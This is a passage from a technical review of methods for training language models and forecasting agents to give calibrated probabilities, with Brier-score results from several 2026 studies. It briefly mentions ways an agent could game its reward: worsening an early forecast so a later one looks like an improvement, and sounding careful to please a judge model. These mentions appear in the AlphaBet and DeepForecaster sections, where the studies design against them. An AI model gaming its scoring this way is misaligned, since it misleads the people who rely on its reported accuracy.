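CALIBER had the better Brier score in six of the eight comparisons. Its calibration error was lower in all six comparisons that didn't use the type of mathematics it was trained on.

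Most of the harm from swapping the targets probably comes from the target for v. If a model usually solves a problem 90% of the time, the swapped reward favours 90% confidence even after an attempt that is clearly wrong. The target for u matters less, because the correctness of single answers equals the success rate on average, so using it only adds noise.

The training schedule may explain part of the 30B result. Finlay and colleagues say the swapped version had 400 warm-up steps and 100 further steps, whereas CALIBER's 30B model had 100 warm-up steps and 400 further steps.

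### What the change in confidence measures

On the three datasets outside mathematics, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 4.97 points after reasoning when its answer was right and fell by 3.61 when it was wrong. These averages conceal large differences:

| Dataset | Change when right | Change when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | −6.2 points | −10.2 points |
| TriviaQA | +17.1 points | +2.7 points |
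| SimpleQA | +4.0 points | −3.3 points |

As in the CALIBER results given earlier, better discrimination came together with general shifts in confidence.

The 30B model's confidence fell on every dataset, partly because its first probabilities were far too high. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, its average first probability was about 88% and its accuracy was 5%. Even on mathematics problems of the type used in training, the figures were about 93% and 82%. Scoring the first probability separately removes the reward for misreporting it, but does not guarantee its accuracy.

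These changes come from reasoning in general, because the model solves the whole problem between the two probabilities. When Finlay and colleagues asked the 7B model whose secretary Della Street was, its confidence rose from 20% to 90% because it retrieved the answer, the fictional lawyer Perry Mason. For another problem, it had to find how many people each flu patient infected if 196 people had the disease after two rounds. It set up the wrong equation, found that no whole number solved it, gave 14 as a guess (the correct answer is 13) and lowered its confidence from 80% to 30%. The second example is closer to self-critique, but the averages combine both kinds of change.

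To train self-critique specifically, a developer could ask the model for its first probability after it answers, as in a before-and-after test, and use whether the answer is correct as the target for both probabilities.

### A forecasting agent with a written belief state

Forecasting agents can record a probability after each stage of their research. Kevin Murphy's agent, first described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (April 2026), takes up to ten steps, such as searching the web or reading a page. At each step it writes a belief state with a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. It also explains why its probability changed.

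Murphy tested the belief state on 400 forecasts, using a scale on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Adding the belief state raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4, which could be due to chance. The test doesn't separate the effect of recording a probability from that of organising the evidence.

The agent chooses each new probability by judgment. Murphy compared this with an explicit use of Bayes' theorem on 80 questions, replaying the same search results for both methods. In the explicit version, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical they would be if it were not. The method added 0.5 to each rating and used the logarithm of their ratio as the strength of the evidence. It then multiplied this by a discount, because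 sources often repeat one another, and added the result to the log odds.

For example, ratings of 8 and 4 would raise a probability of 60% to 74% without a discount, or to 65% with a multiplier of 0.35.

The agent's own judgment had a Brier score of 0.088, against 0.117 for the best explicit version and 0.136 for the starting probabilities. The explicit method did worse even though Murphy gave it an advantage by choosing the multiplier that worked best on these same questions. The ratings may have been poor, so the result is not evidence against Bayes' theorem. When the rater saw the full search text but no earlier evidence, the best multiplier was only 0.05, which gave the ratings almost no weight.

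In one run, the agent estimated whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date. Its probability stayed at 65% for several steps, then dropped to 28% when it submitted its forecast. The site did not make the change. Murphy attributes the drop to the agent finally connecting facts it already had about the site's static maps, which would make it a good example of reconsideration without new evidence. However, the record also lists the static maps as a finding of the search just before the submission, so new evidence may have contributed. In the other four runs on this question, the agent missed the problem.

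### AlphaBet: scoring every dated forecast

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air as an agent that forecasts the same event on several dates. They used 1,028 resolved events and scored each forecast separately against the outcome, so the agent can't raise its score by making an early forecast worse to make a later one look like an improvement.

Training lowered the Brier score on *Forecast-Dojo* from 0.731 to 0.626, on the 0-to-2 scale. Training on one date per event lowered it only to 0.668. A version that carried notes from one date to the next scored 0.630, so access to its earlier view gave no clear benefit.

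To find the source of the improvement, the researchers gave the original and trained models the same articles. The trained model's score was better by about 0.06. It was still better by 0.035 when neither model saw any articles, so much of the improvement seems to be a general correction to its probabilities. The articles the trained model found also improved other models' scores, but only by 0.011 to 0.016.

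AlphaBet's prompt instructs the agent to move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies, and to move the forecast little when the evidence is weak or ambiguous. Ye and colleagues also ask the model in their adaptation of Murphy's agent to explain what each observation implies, including when leaving the probability unchanged is justified. They did not test these instructions separately, but a critique prompt could sensibly include similar ones.

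The study also found that a common step in GRPO can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. GRPO usually divides the rewards for a group of attempts by their standard deviation. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true, and the model's reports are all close to 80%. Small differences between the reports change the Brier score about four times as much when the claim is false as when it is true. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so false outcomes have only a quarter of the influence they should have on training. The 20% chance of a false outcome then counts as only 5%, and training pushes the model towards reporting 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%.

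In the experiment, the final Brier score was 0.763 with this division and 0.673 without it. Some of that gap came from unusable answers, which were more common with the division. But a second pair of models, trained on the logarithmic score, had about equally few unusable answers and still scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The division made no significant difference to how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that it made the scores worse.

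### DeepForecaster: rewarding the reasoning behind an update

Training on outcomes requires resolved questions. Chai and colleagues instead trained their DeepForecaster models using scores from a judge model that had no access to the outcomes. The judge scored each stage of research for the quality of its searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. Its instructions allow full marks for an unchanged forecast if the agent has a defensible basis for it, so an agent doesn't have to change its forecast to score well.

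A judge that reads only the text could reward an agent for sounding careful, so the results need checking against outcomes. On 229 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, this training lowered the agent's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 with the PPO algorithm and to 0.176 with GRPO. However, PPO with the same scoring criteria hardly changed the score of an agent without belief states, which went from 0.198 to 0.197.

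The researchers also scored the probabilities in each agent's first and last belief states:

| Benchmark | Questions | PPO, first | PPO, last | GRPO, first | GRPO, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 229 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| FutureX | 53 | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Polymarket | 126 | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.153 |

The forecasts improved in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the GRPO model's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its score got slightly worse. The PPO model's average score changed little over the last quarter of its updates on all three benchmarks, so its late research barely improved its forecasts.

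The agents kept finding new information, so we can't credit these improvements to self-critique alone. In one case, the PPO model gave a 98% probability that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a given week, because it had found a report of a higher price. It later applied the rule that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its probability to 45%. The price did not reach $188 in the period that counted. A good critique should check whether the evidence meets the rules, but the agent had also seen a market price that favoured "No".
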